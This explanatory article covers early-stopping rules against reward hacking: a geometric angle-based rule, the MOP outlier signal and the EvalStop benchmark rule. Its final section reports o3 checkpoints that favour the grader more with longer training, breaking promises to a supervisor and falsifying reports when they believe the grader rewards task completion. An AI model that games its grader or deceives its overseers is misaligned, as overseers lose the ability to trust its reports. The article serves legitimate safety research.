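The designer can't see where true reward peaks, so an early-stopping rule has to rely on other information. One rule uses an upper limit on how much the proxy and the true reward disagree. In small simulated environments, it prevented all Goodharting but lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. Rules for language models rely instead on warning signs during training. Researchers have tested one of these rules on a single model and another only in simulation.

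### Why the path turns against the true reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses geometry to explain why true reward rises and then falls. A policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each combination of state and action, so it marks a point in space. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many more than three dimensions. Its corners are policies that never randomize. No policy can cross its faces, for instance because the probability of some action has already fallen to zero.

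Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and expected reward rises steadily along it. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree. It is calculated after removing any part of a reward that is the same for every policy. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 90° a step straight along the proxy's direction leaves the true reward unchanged.

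Training tends to follow roughly the steepest path up the proxy reward. Inside the polytope, that path runs straight along the proxy's direction, so the true reward rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it must follow that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest, and this can lower the true reward.

For example, a two-dimensional polytope can be drawn as a room seen from the side. The proxy reward rises fastest straight up, and the true reward rises fastest 60° to the right of vertical. The training path first goes straight up, and each metre raises the proxy reward by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. The path then meets a ceiling that slopes up to the left at 30° from horizontal. Following the ceiling upward raises the proxy reward by 0.5 per metre but lowers the true reward by the same amount.

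If the same ceiling rose to the left at more than 60°, the true reward would keep rising. In general, a face can turn the path in a direction that lowers the true reward only if its slope is smaller than the angle between the two rewards, so a more accurate proxy is safer. The path usually meets many faces, and the proxy rises more slowly after each one, which makes a harmful turn more likely as optimization continues. In the experiments, more accurate proxies tended to have later peaks and smaller drops.

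### A rule based on the worst case

The stopping rule requires an angle θ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin(θ) × size of the proxy reward.

The distance is between the occupancy measures before and after the step. The size of the proxy reward is how much it rises per unit of distance when the path runs straight in the reward's direction, which is its fastest possible rate. So the rule stops training once the proxy rises at less than sin(θ) times that rate. That fraction is 17% for an angle of 10°, 50% for 30° and 87% for 60°.

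In the room example, the proxy rises by 1 per metre on the way up, so training continues. Along the ceiling it rises by only 0.5, which is below 0.87, so training stops where the path meets the ceiling. (The printed pseudocode has the inequality reversed, but the theorem and its corollary give the version above.)

The rule works because a slow rise in the proxy means that the path has turned well away from the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction could be up to θ further away. If the two angles add up to more than 90°, the step would lower at least one possible true reward. Every step before the stopping point is safe because the angles add up to less than 90°, which means the step raises every true reward within θ of the proxy.

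### What the rule prevented and what it cost

The researchers tested the rule in four types of environment: gridworlds of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip off, environments with random transitions between up to 512 states, and branching trees. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies.

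They computed policies directly instead of training a neural network, and increased optimization by making the policies less and less random. They did this in two ways, which gave similar results.

Of the 30,400 cases, 19.3% showed Goodharting. That rate depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often Goodharting occurs in practice.

The stopping rule removed the drop in every case. This mostly confirms the theorem, because the researchers had written both rewards and could calculate the angle between them. The amount of true reward the rule lost is more informative. The table shows this loss, as a range where the two ways of reducing randomness gave different results. The last column shows the largest gain from stopping early in any case.

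| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% | 14% |
| Gridworld, random rewards | 29–31% | 21–22% | 21% |
| Gridworld, one path without penalties | 41% | 36–37% | 62% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% | 49% |

With random transitions, the stopping rule lost almost no true reward in half the cases. On the cliff grids, it typically lost more than 40% of the true reward, which is a large loss given that most runs would never have gone wrong.

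Even among the cases with Goodharting, stopping early didn't always help. A loose linear fit of the gain from stopping against the size of the drop crosses zero at a drop of about 21% of the range between the worst and best possible true reward. For smaller drops, the rule lost more reward than it saved on average.

### Why caution costs reward in healthy runs

The room example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the ceiling rises to the right at 30° instead of to the left. Each metre along it still raises the proxy reward by 0.5, but now raises the true reward by 1, twice as fast as on the way up. The rule stops training here too, because it uses only θ and the proxy's rate of increase, which are the same in both cases. At a typical stopping point, one more step would lower some of the possible true rewards within θ but raise most of them.

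A designer who is less sure of the proxy needs a larger θ, which stops training sooner and gives up more potential true reward. Setting θ too small is more dangerous. If the designer of the first room assumed an angle of at most 20°, the threshold would be 0.34, and training would continue along the ceiling that rises to the left, losing true reward with every metre. In the worst case, a θ that is too small allows as much Goodharting as having no stopping rule.

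The researchers suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, or from how much data went into a learned proxy. They also propose that when the rule would end training, the designer could collect more information to get a better proxy with a smaller θ, then continue training. They prove that this procedure eventually reaches the best policy if the proxies keep improving until θ shrinks to zero, but they did not test it.

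### Outliers as a warning sign

Occupancy measures are expensive to estimate in large environments, so this rule is hard to apply to language models. Miao and colleagues look for unusual answers instead. They turn the link between hacked answers and outliers in their reward model, InfoRM, into a warning signal in four steps:

1. Compute InfoRM's features for answers from the base policy and from the policy in training.
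2. Measure how far each new answer is from the base policy's typical answers, using the same distance as the IBL penalty.
3. Calculate the probability that an ordinary base-policy answer would be at least that far away, assuming that the features are normally distributed.
4. Find the share of new answers for which this probability is below 1%.

They call this share the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), after the distance it uses. If the assumption holds, a policy that hasn't changed should have a MOP of about 1%. With 128 features, a typical answer has a distance of about 11.3, and answers beyond about 13.0 count as outliers. In runs with reward hacking, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. An earlier paper by the same group, *InfoRM* (2024), proposed a different indicator for the same purpose.

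Miao and colleagues used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B on an ordinary reward model. When GPT-4 judged the responses, stopping early gave a substantially higher win rate than letting training continue. Stopping early also beat training with a KL penalty, even with the penalty's coefficient chosen as the best of eight values between 0.0001 and 1.

However, this comparison also favoured early stopping because it covered AlpacaFarm and a set of helpfulness prompts but not harmlessness prompts, on which the KL penalty did better.

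MOP also requires training InfoRM as a monitor, even if the policy learns from a different reward model. MOP measures how unusual answers are rather than how good they are, so it could flag a policy that found an unfamiliar but better way to answer, and it would miss a hack that InfoRM encodes as typical.

### Stopping when an outside score falls

A more direct signal is a score that training doesn't optimize, such as performance on a separate benchmark. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared chips. If a job's benchmark score falls twice in a row, the rule ends the job, frees its chips and keeps the best saved version of the model.

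The rule was tested in a simulator with 200 jobs, 80% of which used RLHF. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest it kept rising, apart from random noise. The simulator measured the score after every 15% of a job.

The table compares EvalStop with two simpler rules. One stops every RLHF job at a fixed point, and the other stops a job when its training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, levels off. Precision is the share of stopped jobs that really involved reward hacking.

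| Rule | Precision | Hacking jobs stopped | Other jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point (50% or 65% of the way) | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The last column appears to include jobs that didn't use RLHF, because the fixed-point rule stops every RLHF job by design but stopped only 64.5% of the healthy jobs. If all of EvalStop's false alarms were RLHF jobs, it stopped about 2.3% of the healthy RLHF jobs, which is still a low rate.

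The training loss was a poor guide because it levelled off at about the same time in healthy and hacking jobs.

EvalStop detects a decline only after it has begun. This delay mainly wastes computing time, because the best saved version is still available. A designer who let every job finish could choose the same version afterwards. When the model was scored after every 15% of training, the rule saved about 10% of the planned computing. Scoring after every 5% raised the saving to 24%.

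Noisy scores made EvalStop less reliable. The simulated declines ranged from 0.10 to 0.30. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, EvalStop caught 89% of hacking jobs with 91% precision. At 0.12, it caught 70% with 81% precision. Waiting for more than two falls didn't work well either, because with four, EvalStop hardly ever stopped a job.

The 98% precision was measured only on artificial curves, which either have one clear peak or never decline. Scores in real training can dip and recover, and Zhang and colleagues say the main missing evidence is a test on real training records.

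### What longer training can add without lowering the score

Even an outside score can mislead if a model does well on it for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether longer training makes a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes a grader will reward. The study used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training.

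To test a saved version of the model, the researchers made two copies and trained each on thousands of invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The second copy's documents said the reverse. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader more than the users.

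Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three features of coding style and for every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions favored the grader more strongly over each of the other three parties. Results for pairings without the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests but smaller and less certain on the other two.

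The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

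A designer who tested honesty only under the second condition would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9%, so a rule like EvalStop would have let training continue. Yet under the first condition, the late version was more than twice as likely as the early one to break its promise. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the gap between the two conditions was also much larger for the late version than for the early one.

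These results come from one training run, and the invented documents created conflicts that the model might rarely meet in practice. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the change. The experiment doesn't measure overall true reward, so it can't identify the best point to stop. Stopping earlier would have produced a model that was less sensitive to the grader, but even the early version broke its promise more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.
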